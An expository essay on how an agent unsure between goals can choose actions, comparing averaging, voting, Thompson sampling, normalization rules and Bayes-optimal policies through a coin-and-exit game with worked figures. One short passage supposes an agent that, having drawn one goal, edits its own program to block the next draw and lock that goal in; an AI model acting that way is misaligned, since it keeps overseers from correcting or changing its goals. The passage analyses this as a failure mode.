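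Adding a constant to all of a goal's payoffs doesn't change the agent's choice, since it raises the average of every route by the same amount. Multiplying the payoffs by a constant can change the choice, because it works like changing the goal's weight. Multiplying the exit goal's payoffs by 3.5 has the same effect as raising its weight from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowering the coin goal's weight to 0.3. An observer of the agent's choices can at best learn the product of a goal's weight and the unit its payoffs are measured in, and so can't tell from the choices how probable the agent thinks each goal is.

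Committed sampling and the voting rule avoid this problem because they use only the weights and each goal's ranking of the routes, which don't change when a goal's unit does. The averaging agent can find compromises because it also uses how much better one route is than another under each goal, but comparing those amounts across goals requires a common scale.

### What behavior reveals about the reward

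The obvious way to look for the missing payoffs is to infer them from the trained networks' behavior. Inferring a reward function from observed behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is always large, and part of it is useless because every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

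As the previous section showed, a posterior over policies does not determine what an averaging agent would do, because we can't infer from a network's choices how much its goal values the routes it doesn't take, or the scale of its rewards. Suppose each network always takes its own goal's route. If both goals value the slow route at 0, the average favors the coin route. If both value it at 0.7, the average favors the slow route. If the exit goal's rewards are all then multiplied by four, the average favors the exit route. All three pairs of reward functions explain the two networks' behavior perfectly.

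*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts. Optimal behavior shows only which actions are best in each state, so every reward function with the same best actions fits it equally well.

Mistakes reveal more, if the agent makes them in a regular way. Skalse and colleagues consider the exponential model of mistakes from the first section, with a number β that sets how rare mistakes are overall: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). For any two actions a and b,

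ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β × (value of a − value of b)

The coin network in the previous section chose the coin, slow and exit routes with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. If we treat the route as a single decision, the coin route is ln(0.50 / 0.05) = 2.30 above the exit route, and the slow route is ln(0.45 / 0.05) = 2.20 above it. On a scale from 0 for the exit route to 1 for the coin route, the slow route has a value of about 0.95 for this network.

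This still doesn't settle the unit, because the probabilities depend only on β times the difference in value. The gap between the coin route and the exit route is 2.30 if β is 1 and 0.23 if β is 10. Someone who knows β for both networks can calculate the average, but someone who guesses β wrong for one network rescales that network's goal by the same factor. Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of freedom remain in the reward even when β is known. One shifts reward between earlier and later steps, and the other shifts it between the possible results of one action without changing the expected reward. Neither changes which policy has the highest average in the same environment.

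The second kind of freedom matters in new environments. If a lever drops a coin half the time in training, pulling it has an expected reward of 0.5 whether the reward is 1 for a coin and 0 for nothing, or 10 for a coin and −9 for nothing. In a level where the lever always drops a coin, pulling it earns 1 under the first reward function and 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's results differ between training and deployment, then for any chosen value, some reward function fits the training behavior and gives the action that expected reward in deployment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads, as they do here.

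*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for agents that receive a bonus for keeping their actions varied, demonstrations under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. But both Cao and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues assume that the behavior comes from the kind of agent in their model, and Skalse and colleagues admit that real demonstrators rarely fit it. For example, a neural network that seeks coins may not have stable values for the routes it never takes.

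Suppose a developer could also learn the preferences over gambles under each goal. Under the coin goal, the slow route would be exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the coin route and a 30% chance of the exit route. This fixes the slow route's payoff at 0.7 on the coin goal's scale, and its payoff on the exit goal's scale would also be 0.7. But Skalse and colleagues show that multiplying a reward by any positive constant leaves all preferences over gambles unchanged. Even complete knowledge of the preferences under each goal would therefore not show how to compare the two scales.

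Recorded rewards are different because they are numbers. Both goals predict a reward of 1 for a successful training level. If the exit goal were multiplied by 4, it would predict 4 where the recorded reward is 1, so it would no longer fit the data. A posterior over reward functions fitted to recorded rewards therefore has a common scale for outcomes that occurred in training, but not for outcomes that never occurred. A goal that gives a reward of 1 for reaching an exit with a coin beside it and 4 for reaching an exit without one would fit every training level, so the probability of such goals depends on the prior.

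### Putting the goals on a common scale

Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison. Someone unsure which moral theory is right can maximize expected "choice-worthiness" (how strong the reasons for an option are according to a theory) only if the theories share a unit. One idea is to match the theories at a point where they agree, as the two goals agree on the value of a successful training level.

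MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) show in *Moral Uncertainty* that the exchange rate between two theories can depend on the case used to set it. Their example compares utilitarianism, which counts years of good life equally, with a version of prioritarianism that takes the square root of each person's years, so that gains for the worse-off count for more. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Both theories imply that saving both is twice as good as saving one, so it seems natural to equate the value of saving one life across the theories. If both people are 16, saving one is worth 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism. If they are 64, it is worth 9 under utilitarianism and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 under prioritarianism, so the exchange rate nearly doubles.

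Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling the theories' scores so that, in any decision, every theory gives its best option the same score and its worst option the same score. *Moral Uncertainty* illustrates this with two equally probable theories. The first scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 90 and 100. The plain averages are 5, 49.5 and 50, so C wins. Once both theories run from 0 to 10, the averages are 5, 9 and 5, so the winner is B, which both theories rate close to their best option. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that matching the extremes is arbitrary, since one could equally well match the distance from the best option to the average option, or from the average to the worst.

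MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that a principle of "equal say" can justify a choice: a theory's influence should depend only on how probable it is. They argue that Lockhart's rule fails this test and that giving every theory the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread, passes it. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* makes the principle precise in two ways and finds that, of the measures it considers, only variance has a reasonable set of axioms under both, though its conclusion is tentative. One can also question the principle itself because, as Sepielli points out, we owe fairness to people, not to theories. We don't owe it to a goal that training left in a network either.

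The main difficulty with variance normalization is that adding an option nobody wants can change which option the agent picks. In the coin level, both goals have the same variance, so the agent takes the slow route, even if someone multiplies the exit goal by 4 first. If the level also has a pit that the coin goal scores at −5 and the exit goal at 0, the coin goal's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) grows from 0.42 to 2.44, while the exit goal's is 0.44. After dividing each goal's payoffs by its standard deviation, the averages are 0.25 for the coin route, 0.91 for the exit route and 0.81 for the slow route. The agent now goes to the exit, because dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the coin goal's differences between the other three routes. Lockhart's rule also switches to the exit.

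Ecoffet and Lehman found this in trained agents facing a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it toward one person. Adding a "doomsday" button that neither theory would ever press made the agents leave the trolley alone in many cases where they had previously diverted it.

Ecoffet and Lehman also tested a method that gives each theory an equal budget of votes to spend on actions and weights the votes by the theory's probability. The doomsday button did not affect this method, but it never compromised in the test designed to check for that. When theories can vote tactically, each spends its whole budget on its favorite option, and the more probable theory wins. In the coin level, this method would take the coin route, as the voting rule does. Ecoffet and Lehman cite Arrow's impossibility theorem to explain why no method has every property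 they want. Under the theorem, any deterministic voting method that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter decide.

Calculating the variance over only the available options can also make the agent's choices inconsistent. Suppose the exit route is blocked, so that only the coin and slow routes remain. Each goal then has one gap between two options, and normalization makes the gaps equal. The coin goal wins by 0.6 to 0.4, and the agent goes for the coin, although it would take the slow route if all three were open. With two options, the method always becomes a weighted vote. Three equally probable goals that rank options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B would therefore make the agent choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

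*Statistical normalization methods* proves that every method of this kind can produce such cycles, and recommends calculating the variance over all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by their prior probability. This removes the cycles, but someone has to supply the probabilities, which are especially hard to know for an agent in unfamiliar situations. Gustafsson also objects, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that rules that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalization, sometimes prescribe a series of choices that is worse according to every theory.

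Another approach, which Ecoffet and Lehman suggest, is to ask human experts what an agent should do when it is uncertain and infer the common scale from their answers. Each answer narrows the range of possible scales. If a developer says that the slow route is right in the coin level, for example, the exit goal's multiplier must lie between about 0.64 and 3.5. This makes the scale a judgment about what the agent should do, which is probably unavoidable if the goals don't come with a common scale.

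### Harsanyi's theorem

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for averaging that does not depend on uncertainty about goals. He considered a decision-maker acting for a group of people. He assumed that everyone, including the decision-maker, agrees on the probabilities and has preferences over gambles that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, standard consistency conditions under which a person acts as though maximizing the expected value of some utility function. He also assumed that the decision-maker is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in the group is. Under these assumptions, the decision-maker's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The weights are positive if the decision-maker also prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

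The theorem also applies to a single agent with several goals, with the goals taking the place of the people. Critch and Russell (2017) state this version in terms of policies in *Servant of Many Masters*. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one goal without being worse for another. Any policy that maximizes an average with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, since an improvement for one goal at no cost to the others would raise the average. The converse, that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the average for some set of weights, is less obvious. Critch and Russell prove it by letting the agent choose between policies at random. In the coin level, the payoffs for the two goals are (1, 0) for the coin route, (0, 1) for the exit route and (0.7, 0.7) for the slow route. By choosing randomly between routes, the agent can reach any point on the lines between these payoffs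 or inside the triangle they form. The set of attainable payoffs is therefore convex, so for each point on its outer edge there is a set of weights for which that point has the highest average.

If the slow route scored only 0.4 under each goal, choosing between the other two routes by a fair coin toss would be better for both goals, with an expected score of 0.5 under each. The agent would then never choose the slow route, whatever the weights, because one of the other two always has a weighted average of at least 0.5.

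The theorem does not determine the weights. The coin route, the exit route and the slow route are all Pareto-optimal at the original payoffs, and each maximizes the average for some weights. The premises don't require the weights to match the posterior probabilities, and multiplying a goal's payoffs by 10 while dividing its weight by 10 leaves the agent's choices unchanged. So an agent that never passes up a chance to do better on one goal without doing worse on another will act as though it averages its goals, but its behavior need not reflect how strongly the training data supported each one.

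### Goals that come with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem requires shared beliefs. Critch and Russell give an example in which beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

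An agent with fixed weights cannot follow it. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, the robot always gives her the whole cake, and if it is below 1/3, Bob always gets it. In between, the robot always splits it. (At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 there are ties, but Critch and Russell show that these don't help.) Their general result is that a Pareto-optimal policy chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

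Here P₁ is the probability, under the first person's beliefs, of what the agent has observed so far given its actions, and E₁[U₁] is that person's expected utility under their own beliefs. When the cake turns out to be red, equal weights of 0.5 become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob, so Alice gets all of it. If both people had the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ would be equal, the relative weights would never shift, and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's.

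The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but the weights need not express any belief about whose goal is right. Alice gets more cake because she and Bob have in effect made a bet on its color, which the robot settles, not because predicting the color makes her more deserving. As with any bet, both can expect to gain only because they disagree. Someone who thinks red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each, less than the 20 they would get from sharing. Critch and Russell assume that the two have already taken each other's opinions into account and still disagree. If they haven't, exchanging evidence first would be better than betting.

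The result applies to a trained agent if its candidate goals come with their own models of the world, as they do when the candidates are whole networks. Suppose the coin network's model gives the chime a probability of 0.5 and the exit network's model gives it 0.25, but the chime has nothing to do with which goal is right. If the agent hears the chime, the weights still move from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.75 and 0.25, and the agent goes for the coin. Otherwise it takes the slow route. Under the coin network's model, this policy has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 for the coin goal. Under the exit network's model, it has an expected value of 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525 for the exit goal, less than the 0.7 from always taking the slow route. The policy is still Pareto-optimal, because Pareto optimality does not require both goals to gain.

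Critch and Russell also prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal in this sense exactly when it is best for an agent that believes a single weighted coin toss decided both which goal counts and which model of the world is true. An agent that treats each goal and its world model as one hypothesis therefore shifts its goal weights automatically. If it instead keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about its goal, the same chime changes what it expects to hear next but leaves the goal weights at 0.6 and 0.4.

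## Drawing one goal and committing to it

Committed sampling does not need a common scale for the goals' payoffs, because the agent follows only the goal it drew. Statisticians designed this procedure for learning which of several options is best while using them, and it works very well for that. But an agent that is unsure of its goal may have no way to learn which goal is right, and then drawing at random can greatly reduce its payoff without giving it any useful information.

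### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a way to divide patients between two treatments while evidence about both was still coming in. His method, now called Thompson sampling, suits any *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose success rates it doesn't know. (A "one-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine.) Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, set out the algorithm, which comes to four steps:

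1. Keep a posterior over the success rate of each action.
2. Draw one possible success rate for each action from its posterior.
3. Take the action with the highest drawn rate.
4. Observe whether it succeeded, update the posterior for that action, and go back to step 2.

In one example, an agent has tried the first action 1,000 times with 600 successes, the second 1,000 times with 400 successes, and the third only 5 times with 2 successes. An agent that always takes the action with the best estimate would keep choosing the first. Thompson sampling chooses the first with probability 0.82, the third with probability 0.18 and the second almost never. Each probability equals the chance that the action is the best one given the data, so statisticians call the rule probability matching. The third action still gets some trials because its success rate is very uncertain after five attempts, while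 after a thousand attempts it is practically certain that the second is not the best.

In the coin example, drawing a goal is step 2 and taking that goal's best route is step 3. Step 4 requires an outcome that gives the agent some evidence about which goal is right.

### Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the reward for an action can come many steps later, so the agent has to draw a model that it can plan with. Malcolm Strens proposed such a method in 2000, and Osband, Russo and Van Roy proved its first performance guarantee in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013). At the start of each episode, the agent draws a complete model of the environment from its posterior, including what each action leads to and the reward it gives. It works out the best policy for that model, follows it to the end of the episode, and updates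 the posterior on everything it saw.

The guarantee concerns *regret*, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned. For S states, A actions, episodes of τ steps and T steps in total, the expected regret is at most of the order of

τ × S × √(A × T × log(S × A × T))

When T quadruples, this bound only slightly more than doubles, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero as T grows. Osband and colleagues also simulated a small task called RiverSwim, which gives a small reward for drifting to the left end of a river and a much larger one for swimming against the current to the right end. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, posterior sampling had a total regret of about 69, compared with about 1,260 for UCRL2, an algorithm that explores by assuming the best case the data allow. This compares only two algorithms on a task built to reward exploration,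 but theoretical results also support posterior sampling. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a version of it can match the worst-case guarantees of optimistic algorithms in a wide range of settings.

### Why the guarantees need feedback

The 2013 proof starts from the fact that, given everything the agent has seen, the true environment and the drawn one have the same probability distribution. The expected regret in an episode therefore equals the expected gap between what the agent's policy would earn in the drawn environment and what it earns in the true one. Because the agent observes its reward at every step, a wrong draw leads to unexpected observations, which move the posterior away from that draw and close the gap.

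In the coin level, the agent earns a payoff of 1 as measured by whichever goal it draws. If the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are the correct probabilities that each goal is right, the draw is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the expected gap between that payoff and the actual reward is 0.48. If the agent sees its reward at the end of the level, a 1 or a 0 shows which goal is right, and the agent earns 1 in every later level. If it never sees its reward, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and it keeps losing an average of 0.48 per level.

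| Agent | Expected total after 1 level | After 2 levels | After 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed sampling, reward visible | 0.52 | 1.52 | 9.52 |
| Committed sampling, no reward visible | 0.52 | 1.04 | 5.20 |
| Averaging one level at a time, reward visible or not | 0.70 | 1.40 | 7.00 |

With feedback, committed sampling overtakes level-by-level averaging by the second level. The averaging agent learns nothing from the reward it sees, because the slow route gives 0.7 under both goals. An averaging agent that planned several levels ahead would notice this and test another route early. Without feedback, the sampler never catches up.

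Russo and colleagues credit Thompson sampling with avoiding trials whose feedback would not help. It does avoid their second action, which the data have ruled out. But in the coin level without feedback, the agent keeps switching between the coin and the exit, although neither trip can teach it anything.

Their account also assumes that the agent knows its reward function and is unsure only about the outcomes of its actions. The trained agent in the coin level, by contrast, can see that it reached the exit without the coin but doesn't know how much that is worth. It could learn this only from a reward signal that continues after training, or from people who correct it or answer its questions.

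The posterior must also give the truth some probability, since no amount of data can raise a probability of zero. The agent must also be able to recover from its experiments, which Osband and colleagues ensure by restarting every episode. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) drops the restarts and proves that the expected value of the agent's policy still approaches the best achievable. Its guarantee on regret, however, needs a "recoverability" assumption, roughly that no mistake does lasting damage.

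### The compromise that no draw selects

Suppose the agent plays a single level and gets no feedback. Before the draw, committed sampling has an expected payoff of 0.6 under the coin goal and 0.4 under the exit goal. The slow route pays 0.7 under each, so it *Pareto-dominates* committed sampling, meaning that it is better for both goals. By the agent's own weights, committed sampling is worth 0.52. This is even less than the 0.6 from always taking the coin route, because a random choice between routes can never have a higher average than the best of them.

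For every weight strictly between 0 and 1, some mixture that includes the slow route beats committed sampling in this level. With a weight of 0.8 on the coin, for example, committed sampling earns 0.8 for the coin goal and 0.2 for the exit goal. The slow route alone no longer dominates that, but an agent that took the coin route a third of the time and the slow route otherwise would earn 0.8 and 0.47.

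The result depends on there being a good compromise, and a slow route that paid only 0.4 under each goal would not be one.

The domination also applies only to the lottery, not to the individual draws. A network that always seeks the coin earns 1 for the coin goal, which no other route can match, so it is Pareto-optimal. In the earlier example of ten training runs that produce six coin networks and four exit networks, every network is efficient on its own. But on average they earn 0.6 for the coin goal and 0.4 for the exit goal, while ten agents on the slow route would earn 0.7 for each. A developer who doesn't know which goal is right should therefore prefer a training method that produces the ten slow-route agents to one that produces the mix of coin and exit networks.

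Committed sampling would never take the slow route even if its payoff were 0.99 under both goals, because step 3 of the algorithm picks whichever action is best under the drawn goal. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023), which studies agents with too little capacity to learn the best action, remarks that Thompson sampling "relentlessly pursues the optimal action" by design. A reader of a Scott Garrabrant essay discussed below gave an extreme case. A suitcase has a six-digit lock. A correct guess at the combination is worth 10, a wrong guess 1, and passing 9. Each of the million combinations is a hypothesis, under which the best action is to enter that combination. An agent that draws a hypothesis therefore always guesses, for an expected payoff of 1.000009, instead of passing for 9.

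One repair is to draw several goals at once. If the agent draws two goals in the coin level and maximizes their plain average, it draws both goals with probability 0.48 and then takes the slow route. With three draws, this probability rises to 0.72, and with very many draws the agent behaves like one that averages with the full weights. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) similarly have the agent draw several models from the posterior and plan for the worst of them, and they prove that its regret still grows more slowly than the number of steps. Planning for the worst draw would also select the slow route whenever both goals came up. But drawing several goals again requires a common scale, and the regret bounds again assume that the agent learns from what it observes.

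### How long a draw lasts

An agent can draw a new goal at every step, in every episode, or once when a copy of it starts up. Training can also fix the goal once for all copies. In the level above, how long the agent kept a goal didn't matter because it chose its route in one decision. Now suppose the coin is ten steps to the left, the exit is ten steps to the right, and the level lasts exactly ten steps. Each goal always requires a step toward its own target, so the agent reaches a target only if it follows the same goal for all ten steps. An agent that resamples at every step reaches the coin with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

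| Steps between draws | Reaches the coin | Reaches the exit | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 1.0% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

How much resampling hurts performance depends on how hard it is to undo a step. Without the time limit, the resampling agent drifts left by two steps in every ten on average, and it reaches the coin before the exit in 98% of levels, after about 48 steps. So when steps are reversible and there is no time limit, an agent that resamples at every step almost always reaches the goal with a weight of 0.6 first, much as it does under the voting rule. Updating the weights on the agent's own past actions, as described earlier, would also prevent the wavering.

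*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes the same flaw in exploration, where resampling at every step "can be extremely inefficient". Their program adds several output branches, called heads, to DQN, a neural network that learns to estimate the value of each action. The heads start from different random values, so they make different guesses about situations the agent has rarely seen. The program picks one head at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Osband and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical program that picked a new head at every step, on chains of states where the best reward came only after a long run of moves to the right. Only the program that kept one head for the whole episode succeeded on long chains. This test used toy problems and three random seeds per setting. On 49 Atari games, the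 committed version reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than ordinary DQN, although that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of commitment.

In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) illustrate the benefit of committing to one draw with a diver on an N-by-N grid. The diver starts at the top left and, at each step, sinks one row and moves left or right. A chest at the bottom right holds either treasure or a bomb, and the diver reaches it only by moving right N times in a row. A diver who moves at random reaches the chest with probability (1/2)^N per dive, so with N = 50 this takes more than a quadrillion dives on average. If the diver instead draws one set of beliefs before each dive and acts on it until the dive ends, she learns what the chest holds within about 2N dives, because roughly half the draws assume treasure and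 send her steadily right.

The distinction between the two periods dates from the first methods of this kind. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, contrast a 1998 algorithm by Richard Dearden and colleagues, which resamples at each step, with one by Strens, which updates once per episode. Both avoid computing the Bayes-optimal policy, which usually takes too much computation. The agent in this research has a single goal and its draws are guesses about the environment, so it learns less when it wavers, whereas in the ten-step coin level wavering keeps the agent from reaching its goal.

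If a task has no natural episodes, someone has to choose how long the agent keeps each goal it draws. Osband, Van Roy and Russo borrow a rule from UCRL2, so the agent draws a new goal when it has doubled its number of visits to some combination of state and action. Each new draw then follows new experience, which is sensible if that experience is informative. Without feedback about the goal, a new draw only changes which goal the agent pursues.

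Once an agent keeps the goal it drew for a whole task, keeping it longer doesn't change either goal's expected payoff, but it does change how the results vary. Over 100 levels, an agent that draws a goal for each level collects about 60 coins, typically give or take 5. If 100 copies each draw a goal at startup and play one level apiece, the total has the same distribution, although each copy would pursue the same goal every time if someone tested it repeatedly. If training makes the draw and every copy inherits it, the total is 100 coins with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4. A harmful goal with a weight of 0.01 would control about 1% of levels if the agent drew a goal for each level, but if training made the draw, it would have a 1% chance of controlling every level.

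Short periods can also be unstable. Suppose an agent draws the coin goal for one level, and that goal also counts coins in later levels. The agent would score better by that goal if it prevented the next draw, for example by editing its own program. The same is true of the exit goal, so whichever goal is drawn first could become permanent. Posterior sampling avoids this because the agent plans only to the end of the current episode, after which the environment restarts.

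### Averaging, voting and sampling compared

The mathematician Garrabrant compares the three rules in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022). In his model, an agent chooses one action each day to try to maximize that day's reward, then sees what happens. It has a posterior over hypotheses about how the environment responds. Replacing the hypotheses with the two goals gives the following results for the three rules in the coin level.

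| Rule | What the agent maximizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The weighted average of the payoffs under each goal | Slow route |
| Voting (which he calls plurality) | The weighted average of the probabilities of taking each goal's favorite action | Coin route |
| Thompson sampling | The weighted geometric mean of the same probabilities | Coin route 60%, exit route 40% |

A weighted geometric mean is the product of the numbers, each raised to the power of its weight. If the agent takes the coin route with probability p and the exit route otherwise, voting maximizes 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Thompson sampling maximizes p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4, which is highest at p = 0.6 and falls to zero if either goal's best route has no chance of being taken. Sampling never chooses the slow route because it isn't the best route for either goal. Any probability given to it would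 leave less for the other two routes and lower the product.

Garrabrant argues for sampling mainly because it helps an agent learn. Suppose a hypothesis is correct except that it predicts wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. If this hypothesis has enough weight, an agent that averages or votes will never take the action and so never discover the error. Occasional random exploration would expose the error, but an agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps making random mistakes forever, and one that explores less and less often may miss a hypothesis that predicts wolves only on certain days. A sampling agent takes the action whenever it draws a hypothesis that recommends it, and its probability of acting correctly approaches 1 if the true hypothesis had some weight at the start.

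This argument is sound for predictions about wolves, though testing whether the wolves are real kills the agent if they are. It doesn't apply to goals the agent gets no feedback on. Both goals in the coin level are consistent with everything the agent will see, so no observation can refute either. Garrabrant himself describes good feedback on what is being optimized as a substantial philosophical assumption.

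He also says that voting has some resistance to "Pascal's mugging", in which an improbable hypothesis controls the agent's choice because the payoff under it would be enormous. We can test this by adding a third goal with a weight of 0.001, under which pulling a lever is worth 10,000 and everything else is worth nothing. The other two goals give the lever no value. The lever's weighted average is 10, against about 0.7 for the slow route, so an averaging agent always pulls it. A voting agent still goes for the coin, and a committed sampler pulls the lever in one level out of a thousand. The claim holds, but voting resists the mugging by ignoring the size of payoffs, even when the size matters. If the coin route destroyed something that the exit goal scored at −1,000, the route's weighted average would be −399.4. The voting agent would still take it every time, and the committed sampler would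 take it 60% of the time.

Voting also depends on how the weight divides among similar goals. Suppose there are two paths to the coin, and the coin goal's weight of 0.6 splits evenly between a version that slightly prefers the upper path and one that slightly prefers the lower. The exit route now wins the vote with 0.4 against 0.3 for each coin path, although the two coin goals together still have most of the weight. An agent that samples one goal and commits to it still heads for the coin 60% of the time.

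That stability supports Garrabrant's other claim, that sampling gives each hypothesis influence in proportion to its probability. This is true of how often each goal is drawn, but not always of how often each is achieved. In the ten-step level, an agent that resamples at every step draws the coin goal 1.5 times as often as the exit goal, but reaches the coin about 58 times as often as the exit. This problem doesn't arise in Garrabrant's model, where each day is a single decision. To avoid it in longer tasks, his "day" would have to cover the whole task. Even then, proportional influence may not be worth having. In the coin level, the agent does better on both goals by taking the slow route than by sampling one goal.

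Both voting and sampling depend on what counts as one hypothesis, as Garrabrant acknowledges. If the two goals became a single hypothesis under which the coin matters with probability 0.6 and the exit with probability 0.4, the best action under it would be the slow route, and all three rules would choose it. Likewise, an agent that treats the combination of the six-digit lock as chance within one hypothesis passes and collects 9. Garrabrant thinks the right boundary between hypotheses depends on context, so applying the rules requires deciding how to group possibilities as well as how to weight them.

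Another rule, Nash bargaining, can find the compromise without a common unit. The agent scores each option by the weighted geometric mean of the goals' expected payoffs, instead of the probabilities of their favorite actions. The slow route scores 0.7 and committed sampling about 0.51. Changing one goal's unit multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. A reply to the reader's comment on the essay discusses this rule, as does *unpacking geometric rationality* (2025), a later explanation of Garrabrant's theory. The rule belongs to a wider approach that gives up one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But the agent has to know where each goal's zero lies, which in bargaining is the payoff if the parties fail to agree. Adding 10 to all of the coin goal's payoffs gives the slow route a score of 3.59 and the exit route 3.98, so the agent goes to the exit.

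## The best policy when the true task is fixed but unknown

The *Bayes-optimal policy* has the highest expected return when the true task is drawn from the posterior and the agent can learn about the task as it acts. In choosing a route, it considers both whether the route is a good compromise between the possible goals and how soon it would show which goal is right. Committed sampling also learns from feedback, but it considers neither when choosing a route.

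### A hidden task in every episode

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. If the agent knows the MDP, it needs neither memory nor randomness, because some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), part of the state is hidden from the agent, so memory can help.

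In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Dibya Ghosh, Jad Rahme and colleagues argue that an agent with limited training faces a POMDP even if it can see everything around it. Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. Each zoo provides a map that shows the right enclosure, so the otters' location is in plain view. But a robot that has trained in only a few zoos may misread a new map, and then it doesn't know what it will find behind the door it picks. Ghosh and colleagues call this the *epistemic POMDP*, because the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. It works as follows:

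1. At the start of each episode, draw one complete MDP from the posterior, given the training data.
2. Keep that MDP until the episode ends.
3. Show the agent the current state, but not which MDP it is in.
4. Score the agent by the rewards of that MDP.

In reality there is one true environment and nobody draws anything. The draw is a way of calculating how well a policy will do. Let J_M(π) be the expected return of policy π in the MDP M, and let D be the training data. Ghosh and colleagues prove that

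return of π in the epistemic POMDP = E[J_M(π) | D]

The right-hand side is the expected return at test time. The two sides are equal because the epistemic POMDP draws its MDP from the distribution of the true MDP given the training data. The best policy in the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected test-time return possible with that training data.

The proof assumes that the true MDP is drawn from the prior, so the prior has to be correct. This is a strong assumption for a neural network, whose prior nobody wrote down. The result also holds only on average over the environments the posterior allows, so another policy may do better in the one the agent faces.

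*Reflect-then-Plan* (2025), which applies the idea to planning, classifies the epistemic POMDP as a case of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, an older model of agents that learn about their environment while acting. Unlike in the general model, only a single test episode counts. An agent with thousands of episodes ahead of it has time to explore thoroughly, as Thompson sampling does, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that an agent with one episode should explore less.

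### Trying until one attempt succeeds

Suppose a level of the coin game ends only when the agent reaches the correct object, which is the coin with probability 0.6 and the exit with probability 0.4. After a wrong attempt, the agent returns to the start and can try again. Its goal is to finish in as few attempts as possible.

An agent with memory should try the coin first and then the exit. It needs one attempt in 60% of levels and two in 40%, so it averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 attempts.

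An agent without memory can't tell whether it has already tried the coin. All it can do is set a probability p of going for the coin at each attempt. If the coin counts, it needs 1/p attempts on average, and if the exit counts, it needs 1/(1 − p). The overall average is

0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p)

The expected number of attempts is smallest when p/(1 − p) = √0.6/√0.4, which gives p ≈ 0.55. The agent should choose each object in proportion to the square root of the probability that it is the correct one, and it then needs (√0.6 + √0.4)² ≈ 1.98 attempts on average.

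| Strategy | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Coin first, then exit | 1.4 |
| Draw an object by its weight; if it is wrong, take the other | 1.48 |
| Coin first, then either object at random | 1.8 |
| Random every time, coin with probability 0.55 | 1.98 |
| Random every time, coin with probability 0.6 | 2 |
| Coin every time | Never finishes in 40% of levels |
| Draw an object by its weight and never change | Never finishes in 48% of levels |

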